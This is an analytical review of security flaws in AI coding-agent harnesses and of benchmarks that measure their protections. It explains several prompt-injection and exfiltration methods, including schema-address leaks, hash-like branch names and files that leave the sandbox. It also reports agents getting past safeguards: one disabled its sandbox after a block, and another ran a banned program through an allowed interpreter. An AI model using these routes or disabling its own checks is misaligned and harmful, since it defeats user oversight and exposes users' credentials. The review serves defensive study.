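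Two other vendors have issued CVEs for similar behaviour. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026) reproduces the record of a flaw in which Cursor ran a project's hook commands without asking the user to approve them. Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) covers a similar flaw in the software behind Amazon Q, which could automatically run commands from a project's configuration. AWS gave it a CVE even though, according to the bulletin, the attack works only if the user trusts the workspace when prompted. Under Google's view of folder trust, running those commands would be intended behaviour.

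A project can also become unsafe after the user trusts its folder. If the user later downloads a malicious change that adds a hook, Claude Code and Gemini CLI run the hook under the earlier approval. This is a trust handoff, because the decision to trust one version of the project carries over to the next. Codex requires separate approval for new hooks, which catches them but adds more prompts. As Gabay points out, many people already accept the folder prompt without thinking, and they may well do the same with the extra prompts.

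### Can a classifier take the person's place?

This kind of fatigue is one reason vendors have moved towards automatic review. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, published on 8 July 2026, tested two such systems, Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review. Researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov altered a copy of an open-source library to include a hostile program and misleading documentation, then asked each agent to test the library's security. Both agents ran the hostile program on the researchers' machine without asking a person.

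The researchers designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 identified something about the planted files that didn't fit, but the agent ran the program anyway. The attacker had supplied much of the material the classifier used to judge whether an action was safe.

The brief shows that this failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often. Khlaaf and Milanov write that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no success rate and used a single library. They also stopped once the program had run, so they didn't test how much damage a tight sandbox would have prevented. Larger tests are needed to measure how much automatic approval adds to the overall risk. The attack fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies, but the researchers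 informed both companies anyway.

AI Now doesn't recommend going back to human approval. It cites research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, and notes that people pay less attention as prompts repeat. A reviewer without security training might also have approved the program. In the symlink cases, the harness could help a person by showing the real path. It has no equally simple fact to show about an unfamiliar program, because even an expert may struggle to work out what the program will do.

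The institute advises against letting any agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. That would rule out the volunteer's bug-fixing agent and most other uses of coding agents. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the AI company Polygraf AI agrees that a better model won't solve prompt injection, but he doesn't accept that this undermines the use of AI for defence. He blames setups that put untrusted data, command execution and access to sensitive systems in a single process, with only a classifier to guard it.

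Separating those powers seems more workable than a ban, and OpenAI did something similar when it split its CI job in two. An agent that reviews a stranger's library on a disposable machine with no credentials or network connection might still run the hostile program, but the attacker would gain very little.

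## What weaknesses come from software that harnesses share?

Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that six products mishandled symbolic links, which are decades old. A harness inherits many other parts. It may run inside a code editor, fetch plugins through git, show web pages in a built-in browser and start tools through MCP. Other people wrote most of that software, often before anyone had connected a language model to it, and they made reasonable assumptions about who would use it.

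Competing products can share a weakness in three ways. They may contain the same code, so that a bug in it affects all of them until each vendor installs a corrected version. They may rely on the same convention, such as git's rule for interpreting an ambiguous name, in code each vendor wrote itself. Or their engineers may make the same mistake independently. All three lead to similar headlines but need different repairs. One maintainer can correct shared code for everyone. A convention that many other programs depend on probably won't change, so each vendor has to protect its own harness. When engineers make the same mistake independently, there is no common source to correct, so each vendor has to find the mistake in its own code.

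### A bug in a borrowed library

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent from the company Anomaly, inherited a vulnerability from another developer's library. OpenCode used the library to open the login web pages that some MCP servers require. On Windows, the library passed the page's address to the system's command shell without quoting it properly, so the shell could run part of the address as a command. OpenCode's developers had assumed that opening a web address was harmless, whoever supplied it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that Pillar Security found a malicious MCP server could use this flaw to run code on a developer's machine.

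Anomaly fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33, released on 28 September. The new version checks the type of address it receives and uses a corrected library. Pillar says the library upgrade was the more important change, because a hostile address can pass the check by looking like an ordinary secure one. Any other Windows program that gives untrusted addresses to the old library probably has the same flaw, and the same upgrade would fix it.

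Affected installations are hard to identify because Anomaly released the fix without a CVE or an advisory, and Pillar warns that automated vulnerability scanners will miss them. Pillar rates the flaw at 9.8 out of 10, but Anomaly told Pillar that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model.

### Editors designed for a person at the keyboard

An integrated development environment (IDE) is a code editor combined with tools for running and testing programs. Security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months testing AI agents in IDEs, and in December 2025 he disclosed more than 30 flaws under the name IDEsaster. The Hacker News (2025) reports that 24 of them have CVE identifiers.

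The inherited component was the editor. An IDE does many things automatically when a file changes, such as applying new settings or downloading related files. That was fairly safe as long as a person had made the change. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* explains that nobody designed these editors for autonomous components. A stranger whose text can steer the agent can also trigger the editor's automatic features. Marzouk's attacks combined prompt injection with features that worked as intended, so a search for ordinary coding errors could easily have missed them.

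One such feature checks files written in JSON, a common text format for settings and data. A JSON file can give the web address of a schema, which describes what the file should contain, and the editor downloads the schema to check the file. An agent under an attacker's influence can write a file whose schema address contains stolen data. The editor then sends out the data when it requests the schema, so the agent doesn't need to make a network request itself.

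The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes an attack that used the same feature. Codespaces is GitHub's online development environment. When a developer opened a codespace from an issue, the built-in Copilot agent received the issue's description as a prompt, including any instructions a stranger had hidden in it. Orca Security showed that such instructions could lead Copilot to follow a symbolic link to an internal file, read an access token from it and leak the token through a schema address. Microsoft has since patched the flaw. The attack shows that a vendor has to consider many routes to the same editor feature. It doesn't prove that anyone ignored Marzouk's warning, because Orca may have found the flaw before he published.

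IDEsaster affected every product that Marzouk tested, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie, Cline, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. These results are not all independent, because many of the products share code. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro derive from the open-source code of Microsoft's VS Code, and Copilot, Roo Code and Cline commonly run as extensions inside it. A weakness in how VS Code handles files could therefore affect most of these products.

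Shared code can't explain all of these weaknesses. Zed has its own code, and so do the JetBrains editors that Junie runs in. Marzouk told The Hacker News he was most surprised that several attack chains worked on every AI IDE he tested. Editors conventionally include automatic features of this type, even when they don't share code.

The convention also makes a complete fix difficult. Vendors have fixed individual flaws, and AWS published its own advisories, but the features will probably stay because developers rely on schemas and project settings. A more general fix would treat the agent's changes differently from the user's. For example, the editor could ask the user before contacting a new address named in a file that the agent wrote. The editor would then have to record who made each change, which was unnecessary when one person made them all.

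### Git and the version that was never checked

A plugin is an add-on that gives a coding agent new tools or instructions. Users get plugins through marketplaces, which are catalogues that list where to fetch each one, often a git repository. The repository's owner could change the code after a reviewer has approved it. To keep such changes from reaching users, the catalogue can pin the plugin to a single commit, a saved version of the code that git identifies by a 40-character string called a hash. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's documentation describes a pinned install in Copilot's command-line agent as immune to later changes in the repository's branches.

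On 17 September 2026, Air Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that could make pinning fail in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four agents requested the pinned version from git but did not check that they had received it. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains the two ways git could return something else.

Claude Code, Codex and Copilot requested the plugin version by its commit hash. But a git branch, a movable label for a line of work, can have almost any name, including one that looks exactly like a hash. If a string matches both a branch and a commit, git uses the branch. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the pinned hash lead to different code, and the agent would report no problems with the install.

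Gemini CLI downloaded the correct commit, then opened it through FETCH_HEAD, git's temporary label for its latest download. If a branch was also named FETCH_HEAD, git could open that branch instead of the commit.

One line of code would fix both by comparing the version on the disk with the pin and stopping if they differ. Harness vendors can't easily change Git's rules for resolving names, which are a shared convention, but leaving out the comparison was each vendor's own mistake. Gemini CLI fetched plugins differently from the other three and still lacked the comparison, which suggests that Google, at least, made the mistake independently rather than inheriting it in borrowed code.

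An attacker must control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking over someone else's. The repository must also be on a host that accepts the deceptive branch name. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* quotes Air Security as saying that GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, while Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers allow them. The attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot needs such a name. Gemini CLI's flaw involves a different name, so banning hash-like names wouldn't by itself prevent an attack on it.

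Under those conditions, the attack requires no action from the user. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moves its pin to a new version, the agent fetches the plugin again, and an attacker can substitute other code at that point. Red Hat (2026), in guidance on Claude Code plugins, warns that plugins run outside any sandbox with all of the user's permissions. It also describes updates with no pin or content check, where reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever is on its default branch. Plugin4Shell works by bypassing a pin, so it mainly affects more careful users, whose plugins are pinned.

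Air Security cites its earlier research as evidence that attackers could take over enough repositories. A plugin it built spread to more than 26,000 agents before its removal, and the company found 925 hijacked skills (packaged instructions for agents) that had reached 134,000 agents. These are Air Security's own counts, and the company sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected customers from Plugin4Shell. The evidence for the flaw doesn't depend on these counts, since OpenAI's public changelog describes the missing check.

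Air Security found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared the company's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fix | Vendor's response | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, dated 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to Air Security on 17 June | The release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | OpenAI added the check; Air Security verified it on 12 August | The changelog names the check |
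| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub says its platform blocks the deceptive names | No changelog entry for a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it was retiring the product | Google moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

Digital Matters found no CVE or vendor advisory for Plugin4Shell. Customers deciding whether to update would have seen items about connections, scrolling and loading speed in Anthropic's release notes.

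GitHub and the researchers disagree about who should guarantee that a pin holds in Copilot. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub says its platform already prevents branches and tags from imitating commit hashes. The researchers reply that Copilot also accepts plugins from repositories hosted elsewhere. GitHub's rule protects plugins on GitHub, which may well be most of them, but it can't protect those on other sites, and GitHub promises in Copilot's documentation that a pin will hold. The repair is also small, so the researchers have the better case.

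Google's response leaves existing Gemini CLI installations exposed for as long as people use them. Gemini CLI's replacement, Antigravity, doesn't have the pinning system that the attack relies on, according to Help Net Security. The bypass therefore doesn't work on Antigravity, but users still need assurance that the plugin they run is the one somebody reviewed.

### Files that leave the sandbox

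Pillar Security and the security company Cymulate found a related weakness in sandboxes. An agent inside a sandbox wrote a file that it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later trusted the file. The inherited components are the host programs, such as the editor, git or the harness itself when it next starts. They all read files in the workspace, and some of those files specify what the programs run.

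An agent confined to the workspace can still affect things outside it, which the vendors had assumed was impossible. A sandbox checks each action as it happens and usually permits writing a file in the project folder. When a host program later acts on that file, it runs outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. OpenAI's CI job involved the same kind of trust handoff.

Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Cursor CLI, AWS Kiro, the Codex desktop app, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI as vulnerable to attacks in which malicious project content runs code on the host without approval. In some cases, opening the project is enough. Cymulate says the five tools were susceptible to different forms of the attack. This suggests more a repeated mistake than a shared bug, with each vendor leaving a different route from the project's files to a program with more authority.

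One possible fix is to make the dangerous files read-only inside the sandbox, as OpenAI did for git hooks. This requires a complete list of the files that can control a program on the host, and the vendor doesn't control all of those programs. A developer who installs a new editor extension may add a configuration file that can start a program but isn't on the harness's list. Vendors can also miss files that their own products read, as OpenAI did when it failed to protect AGENTS.md in Codex.

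Another approach is to let the agent work on a separate copy of the project and bring back only reviewed changes. This prevents hidden configuration files from being copied back unnoticed. Some risk remains because developers run the code that the agent writes. If the agent has altered a test or build script, the script will run with the developer's permissions the next time the developer uses it. Reviewers can at least concentrate on changes that cause something to run automatically, which are usually a small part of the total.

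### Browsers inside the harness

Several vendors have added a browser to the harness so the agent can preview a website or read a page. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes weaknesses that Forever Security found in five products with built-in browsers: VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex and Claude Desktop.

Standalone browsers treat every page as potentially hostile. A page can't run commands on the computer, a local page can't read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows. Each vendor relaxed some of these protections so the agent could work, and assumed the rest would still hold. Forever found that one of the three rules failed in every product.

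In VS Code, Claude Desktop and Codex, a local page could read files across the whole disk. VS Code and Claude Desktop tried to limit a page to its project folder, but the limit didn't cover web workers, background scripts that a page can start. Codex had no folder limit. The attack only required the developer to click a link that the assistant offered while setting up a hostile project. On Forever's test machine, the page collected and sent out login keys and other credentials.

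GitHub Copilot let a page report its own address and checked only that the text looked like a web address. A fake sign-in form could therefore appear under GitHub's real login address. The agent's list of open tabs repeated the false address, so asking the agent which site was open wouldn't have exposed the fake.

In Cursor, a web page showed a harmless-looking button that hid a command for the agent. The agent asked to run the command, and the user could approve it with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack depends on the model and doesn't always work, but it shows that a sandbox offers limited protection if the agent can switch it off.

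Cursor fixed its flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever's report, without replying to the researchers. GitHub fixed Copilot in version 1.1.29 on 13 October, before Forever had filed a report on Copilot. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October. Help Net Security lists only those two as unfixed, which implies Anthropic had fixed Claude Desktop.

Anthropic had declined Forever's report of 23 July, though it accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day. Microsoft also declined Forever's report, and both companies cited the folder-trust prompt. Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, says that people have to accept the prompt because a harness is unusable in an untrusted project, so it "provides zero protection to the user." That may be too strong, since a user can still refuse to open a suspicious project. But VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted local pages to the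 project folder even after the user had trusted it. The vendors evidently didn't intend trusting one folder to give those pages access to the rest of the disk, so the trust prompt is a weak reason not to fix the gap.

The five products share a type of component and a reason for relaxing its rules, but they failed in different ways, which suggests that the vendors mostly made their mistakes independently. VS Code and Claude Desktop may be an exception. They had the same gap, and both use Electron, a framework that packages a browser engine inside a desktop program. The gap may come from how Electron handles web workers, or both teams may have overlooked the same thing. If Electron is responsible, other products built on it need checking too.

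### A protocol that starts programs

Harnesses from competing vendors can use MCP to reach the same servers. Many developers also add MCP to their products with the same software development kits (SDKs), packages of ready-made code that Anthropic originally published. In April 2026, OX Security disclosed what it considered a systemic flaw in the SDKs.

MCP lets an application start a server on the same machine by running a command from its configuration. The SDKs run the command without checking that it starts an MCP server. The design depends on the command coming from someone entitled to run programs on that machine, such as a developer editing their own settings. That condition is not met when an application accepts the configuration from a public web form, a stranger's repository or an agent that has read hostile text. OX found products in which outsiders could influence the command and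 so run their own code.

The estimates of the flaw's reach come from OX, which counted more than 150 million downloads of affected software and estimated up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. News reports repeat these numbers but don't independently confirm them. Downloads are a particularly poor measure of how many people are at risk, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and a product can include an SDK without giving outsiders access to its configuration. The number of products that do give outsiders access would be more useful, but it is much harder to measure.

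Anthropic declined to change the design. It told OX that the behaviour was expected, and that developers who use the SDKs are responsible for controlling which commands the SDKs receive. This position has a good technical basis, because starting a local MCP server always means running a program, and the SDK can't determine from the command whether that program is useful or hostile. A fixed list of approved commands would break legitimate servers, and an approved program can still have a dangerous option, as git did.

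OX replies that a change in the shared code would protect everyone who builds on it, while Anthropic's position leaves each developer to discover the danger separately. For instance, the SDKs could refuse to start a server until the application declared where the command came from. Developers could still declare a false source, but they would at least have to consider the question. Products that adopt a shared protocol inherit its defaults, so even a modest improvement to the protocol could reach many of them.

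Anthropic divides responsibility the same way for its own harness, consistent with what it told OX. When Claude Code let a repository approve its own MCP servers, Anthropic accepted that as a vulnerability in Claude Code and fixed it there, without changing how MCP starts a server. But if the company that created the protocol could overlook who was choosing the command, many developers with less MCP experience probably will too.

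## What do tests across many harnesses show?

Researchers found most of the flaws in the previous sections by picking a product, looking for a way in and publishing what they found. This proves that a weakness exists, but not how much a given protection usually helps, because researchers rarely write up the attacks that failed. Measuring that requires running the same attacks on several harnesses, with the protection off and then on, and counting the failed attacks too. Zhu and colleagues did this for coding agents in October 2026, after surveying which protections the products have.

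### Ten mechanisms in 40 harnesses

The survey covers 27 open-source harnesses and 13 closed ones. The researchers listed ten security mechanisms, using documentation and, where they could get it, source code. Six restrict the agent's actions: network isolation, path restriction (which files it may touch), read-only mode, permissions for MCP tools, command allowlisting and command denylisting. An allowlist names the commands that may run, or may run without approval, and a denylist names the ones that may not. Project trust determines whether a repository's own settings and instructions take effect. Prompt-injection filtering looks for hostile instructions in what the agent reads, and audit logging records what the agent did. The tenth, auto-approve, removes a safeguard.

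Three language models and two researchers separately rated whether each of 40 products had each of ten mechanisms, for a total of 400 product-mechanism pairs. A rating stood if at least three of the five raters agreed. They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 pairs and absent in 83, and the other 112 remained unresolved. A weakness of this rule is that the three models could outvote both researchers, even though the models agreed with one another less closely than the researchers did.

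Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 are off until the user turns them on. These include 26 auto-approve modes, which ought to be off by default. Without auto-approve, the count is 83 of 175 protections, still nearly half. Some of these defaults are easy to defend. Few people would want a coding agent that can't write code, for example, so it makes sense that read-only mode is optional in 30 of the 31 products that have it.

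Closed products account for much of the uncertainty. The researchers couldn't resolve 69 of the 130 cells for closed products, compared with 43 of 270 for open-source products. They also couldn't tell whether any of the 13 closed products filters prompt injections. A vendor may have a filter and choose not to describe it, so the survey can't show that closed products are less safe.

The researchers classed Claude Code as open-source only because they used an unofficial copy of its code, recovered from version 2.1.88. Anthropic fixed the Hugging Face leak and the plugin flaw in later versions, so the ratings apply to an older version than customers now run.

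### One protection at a time

For the tests, Zhu and colleagues chose six harnesses in which the survey had confirmed all the mechanisms or all but one, so they are better equipped than the typical product. The six were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and gptme, an open-source agent. All ran the same model, GLM-5.2, on 23 coding tasks, with ten trials of each combination of task, harness and setting, for a total of 2,500 trials.

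Each task combines a legitimate request with planted material that presents a harmful step as routine. In one, the user asks for a scheduler that retries failed jobs, and maintenance notes in the repository list emptying a queue as a required first step. After the agent stops, ordinary programs that it can't access check what happened. The scheduler task has nine checks for the requested work and five for harm, such as whether a secret token left the machine.

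Attack success rate usually means the share of test runs in which the attack has its intended effect, and utility means the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes. Zhu and colleagues instead calculate both as shares of individual checks, so a run can count as partly successful, and a task with many checks affects the result more.

| Mechanism | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off → on | Utility, off → on | Change in utility (points) |
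|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% | +18.3 |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% | −34.0 |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% | −1.5 |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% | +5.2 |
| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% | +0.3 |
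| MCP permissions | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% | +0.5 |
| Project trust (on = project marked untrusted) | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100.0% → 80.0% | −20.0 |
| Prompt-injection filter | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% | −1.9 |

The researchers calculated the last column before rounding, and they left audit logging out because it records actions without stopping them.

Each row of the table uses its own two to four tasks, so the table doesn't rank the protections. With read-only mode off, only 8.3% of the attack checks succeeded, so the mode had little to prevent. A single task can also account for most of the successes in a row. With MCP permissions on, 185 of the 195 remaining successes came from one task, in which false business records reached the agent through a database tool that was working normally. Blocking suspicious tools doesn't prevent this kind of attack.

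The results for auto-approve are the most alarming in the table. With auto-approve off, a second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed the permission requests instead of a person. The 29.2% for that setting is therefore closer to a test of the automatic review that vendors now offer than of human approval. A person might do better, or might start approving everything after many prompts.

The gain in utility from auto-approve is also uneven. Most of it came from gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, which completed much less of the work when the reviewer was involved. In Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, utility changed by less than three points, so at least on these two tasks, auto-approve saved users some interruptions but had almost no other benefit. Attack success in Gemini CLI rose from 3.3% to 100% with auto-approve.

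### What does security cost?

The large utility losses come from network isolation and read-only mode, and their size depends heavily on the tasks tested. With network isolation on, the agents passed 162 fewer utility checks, 161 of which required the network. Results for local code barely changed. In Claude Code, read-only mode reduced utility from 66.2% to 58.8% on an audit task, but from 82% to 20% on a task called Takeaway Ordering. Across the six harnesses, most of the loss from read-only mode was on checks that required the agent to save changes. A team that uses an agent to review code could therefore probably leave read-only mode on with little loss of utility, but the mode would prevent an agent from fixing bugs.

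In the network case, the legitimate and malicious steps needed the same permission. One task required the agent to install a package, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. Blocking the network stopped both. A narrower rule that allowed access only to the package registry might have let the installation proceed and still blocked the theft, though the Hugging Face leak shows that data can also leave through an approved site.

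Security controls can also improve an agent's work. The denylist raised utility by 5.2 points, and about half of that gain came from reports that were now valid because they no longer contained a copied signing key.

Path restriction may also increase computing use. With it on, gptme's input to the model rose from about 180 million tokens (the units of text a model reads) to about 602 million. No other harness showed a comparable increase, so this may be specific to how gptme reacts when the restriction blocks it.

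### The same setting in different harnesses

Averages hide how differently the six products behave. The next table gives attack success for each harness under three protective settings.

| Harness | Second model reviews requests | Command allowlist on | Path restriction on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43.3% | 23.3% | 97.5% |
| Codex CLI | 81.7% | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 3.3% | 41.7% | 95.0% |
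| GitHub Copilot | 1.7% | 41.7% | 90.0% |
| gptme | 45.0% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen Code | 0.0% | 18.3% | 90.0% |

No product scored near the 46.9% average for path restriction. Codex and gptme stopped every attack, and the others stopped almost none. The attacks used helper programs to write or delete files outside the permitted folders, so a rule that covered only the agent's own editing tool would have missed them. A sandbox enforced by the operating system also restricts the programs that an agent starts, and *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one in Codex. That may explain Codex's result, although the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause. But *Harness Engineering* also describes a sandbox in Gemini CLI, where 95% of the path attacks succeeded. Customers still have to find out whether a product's sandbox is on and what it covers.

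Codex did far worse with a command allowlist. Qwen Code did best on that test, but in one trial the agent got around the allowlist. The harness blocked an unauthorised checking program, and the agent later ran the same program through a Python interpreter that was on the list. The trial still passed every check for the requested work and every check for harm. In another trial the agent finished the task without the program, so it wasn't needed.

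Codex may have done poorly under review simply because harmful steps inside its sandbox never reached the reviewer. It asks for approval mainly when an action would go beyond the sandbox.

When the researchers marked the project as untrusted, Gemini CLI did not start in any of its 40 trials, which accounts for all the utility lost in that row. The other four harnesses kept working, and attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%. One attack still succeeded every time in all four. It came from the project's own instructions, which presented disclosing a private ticket as a routine step. These results bear on the dispute over what trusting a folder means, because a user who declines to trust a project might reasonably expect the harness not to follow its instructions.

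Only gptme could be tested with prompt-injection filtering both on and off. The filter reduced the successful checks from 16 to 14 out of 60. It looks for phrases typical of an injection, but these attacks read like ordinary office procedure.

### When the model changes too

Zhu and colleagues ran every harness with the same model, which makes the harnesses easier to compare, but few people use the resulting combinations. Claude Code customers normally run Claude, and Codex customers normally run OpenAI's models. Another model might refuse more of the planted steps, or follow them more competently.

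*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) varied both the harness and the model. The researchers tested three general-purpose assistants, OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot, which can work with messages, accounts and payments as well as files. In each of the 128 cases, the owner sends three messages, and something the agent will read, such as a setup guide, contains a hostile instruction. The researchers ran every case three times in simulated environments, with four models on all three harnesses and two more on OpenClaw alone. The table gives attack success for the four models tested on all three harnesses.

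| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |

With GLM-5.2, the model that Zhu and colleagues used, attacks succeeded more than four times as often on OpenClaw as on Nanobot. Nanobot was the safest of the three harnesses with that model, but Hermes was the safest with MiniMax M3. The safety ranking of harnesses can therefore depend on the model used in the test. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark of 328 cases on seven harnesses, likewise found that changing either the harness or the model substantially affected how well the system contained an attack.

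Less reasoning may explain some of OpenClaw's poor results compared with Nanobot's, because Bai and colleagues ran OpenClaw at its lowest thinking setting and otherwise kept the model providers' defaults. The harnesses also differed in their instructions and tools. A separate model, GPT-5.4, judged the runs, and in a sample of 360 its verdicts on attack success matched fixed checks 89.7% of the time. A fourfold difference is probably not noise, though small differences in the table could easily be.

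Claude Opus 4.7, one of the two models tested only on OpenClaw, had an attack success rate of 47.7%. Anthropic reported about 0.1% for a single attempt against the same model on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the two tests measure different things. In many HarnessRisk cases, the harm comes from one bad value in a change the owner requested. For example, the owner asks the agent to set up a document index, and the supplied template would store a password in plain text and share the index too widely. The template contains nothing that looks like an instruction to act against the user. Configuration cases had the highest average attack success rate on all three harnesses.

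Identifying a risk also didn't reliably prevent an attack. MiniMax M3 on OpenClaw explicitly identified a risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attack still succeeded in 31.2%. Across the 12 shared combinations, those that detected more risks generally had fewer successful attacks, but the link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for differences between models and harnesses. AI Now's researchers had also seen agents notice a risk and fail to act on it.

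Some of the scoring is debatable. In several cases about stored memory, the agent first treats a document as untrusted, then saves its contents after the owner describes it as approved. Bai and colleagues interpret this as the harness losing track of where the document came from, but the agent could also have believed its owner, who is entitled to approve the document.

### Treating the model like an untrusted user

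*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, May 2026) argues that a harness should stay secure even if someone tricks its model, just as an operating system has to stay secure even if someone tricks one of its users. In this comparison, the model is a user who might fall for any trick, tools are the controlled routes to powerful functions, and the harness is the kernel, the core that decides what each request may do.

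Researchers tried 16 attacks on four assistants: OpenClaw, Nanobot, the security-focused IronClaw, and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw in a sandbox. The attacks came from a messaging contact or an add-on skill. Monitoring software in the operating system recorded whether each attack had its forbidden effect, which is more reliable than asking the agent what it did.

All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw, and seven each on IronClaw and Nanobot. Four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, mostly because it lacks the features they need, and one didn't apply to Nanobot. Nanobot therefore blocked eight attacks and IronClaw five, although IronClaw is the one designed around security. But the researchers had switched on Nanobot's sandbox, as its documentation recommends, and it stopped all five attacks in the sandbox group. The sandbox is off by default, so an ordinary installation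 would probably do worse.

Two attacks worked on all four assistants. One read another user's conversation, and the other sent messages to people the agent should not have contacted. None of the assistants keeps each tool's data separate from the rest of the model's context, so one tool's output can influence the next tool.

Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts. Their results therefore show which attacks are possible but not how often they succeed, and shouldn't be compared with the percentages from the other benchmarks. Most of the attacks also worked when they repeated them on IronClaw with two other models, though some needed new wording. They left out coding agents because they consider those more tightly controlled, but the symlink and sandbox flaws described earlier suggest that they overestimate those controls.

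OpenClaw did worse than Nanobot in both this study and HarnessRisk, where the order held for all four shared models. The two teams used different attacks and judged success differently, so their agreement is some evidence that the difference is real. It may not hold for today's OpenClaw, however. Bai and colleagues published in August but tested version 2026.3.24, and the project had received more than 100 CVEs in its first months. Rapid repair makes it harder to compare products using published scores.

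### Two proprietary agents from the inside

Zhu and colleagues did not run any of the 13 products they classed as closed. The nearest evidence on such products comes from IBM Research, whose staff broke into two unnamed proprietary agents in 2025, with permission and with access to the first one's code. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) found that commercial development and formal review had not prevented the weaknesses familiar from open-source agents.

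The first product read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes once a maintainer had tagged the report. An outsider could add instructions to a report that were hidden on the page the maintainer saw but present in the raw text the model received. The assistant also tended to rely on the report when it contradicted the code, which let an attacker steer the proposed fix.

The assistant's developers had restricted it to a list of approved commands and banned their dangerous options. But they missed some lesser-known options that can start other programs, much as Anthropic did with git. IBM's testers used these options to run code on the machine that hosted the assistant. From there they could connect to an outside server and reach stored copies of other customers' repositories.

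The second product, a platform for building agents, let users run unrestricted Python code on the assumption that they would add safeguards before putting an agent to real use. The model identified one of the testers' programs as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it. A debugging page also let users run code without involving the model. The container that should have isolated each user's work allowed unrestricted internet access and kept files between sessions, so one customer might have found another's data.

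Eykholt and colleagues then asked the developers which protections they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's team replied that a maintainer who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." The developers had also trusted a cloud system that had hosted ordinary applications safely. Its monitoring did not flag the agent's traffic because it came from inside the company's own network.

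The paper covers only two products, gives no success rates and doesn't report whether the vendors fixed the flaws. Access to the code sped up the testers' work, though they believe a determined outsider could have found the same flaws. To learn whether agent security had improved since 2025, they also reviewed OpenClaw's code from February 2026. They found many added defences, but the main session ran outside any sandbox by default, so an attacker who misled the agent could have it switch those defences off. OpenClaw is open-source, so the review can't show whether the two proprietary products, or others like them, are safer now.

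## Do shared design assumptions cause the recurring failures?

Meged's claim of "a shared architectural assumption" is testable only if it names a particular belief. Every vulnerability involves trusting something that turned out to be unsafe, so without a named belief the claim fits any set of software flaws. One testable version is that designers at competing vendors shared a false belief, such as that a path inside the workspace always leads to a file inside the workspace, and that this belief led each of them to leave out the check that would have prevented the flaw.

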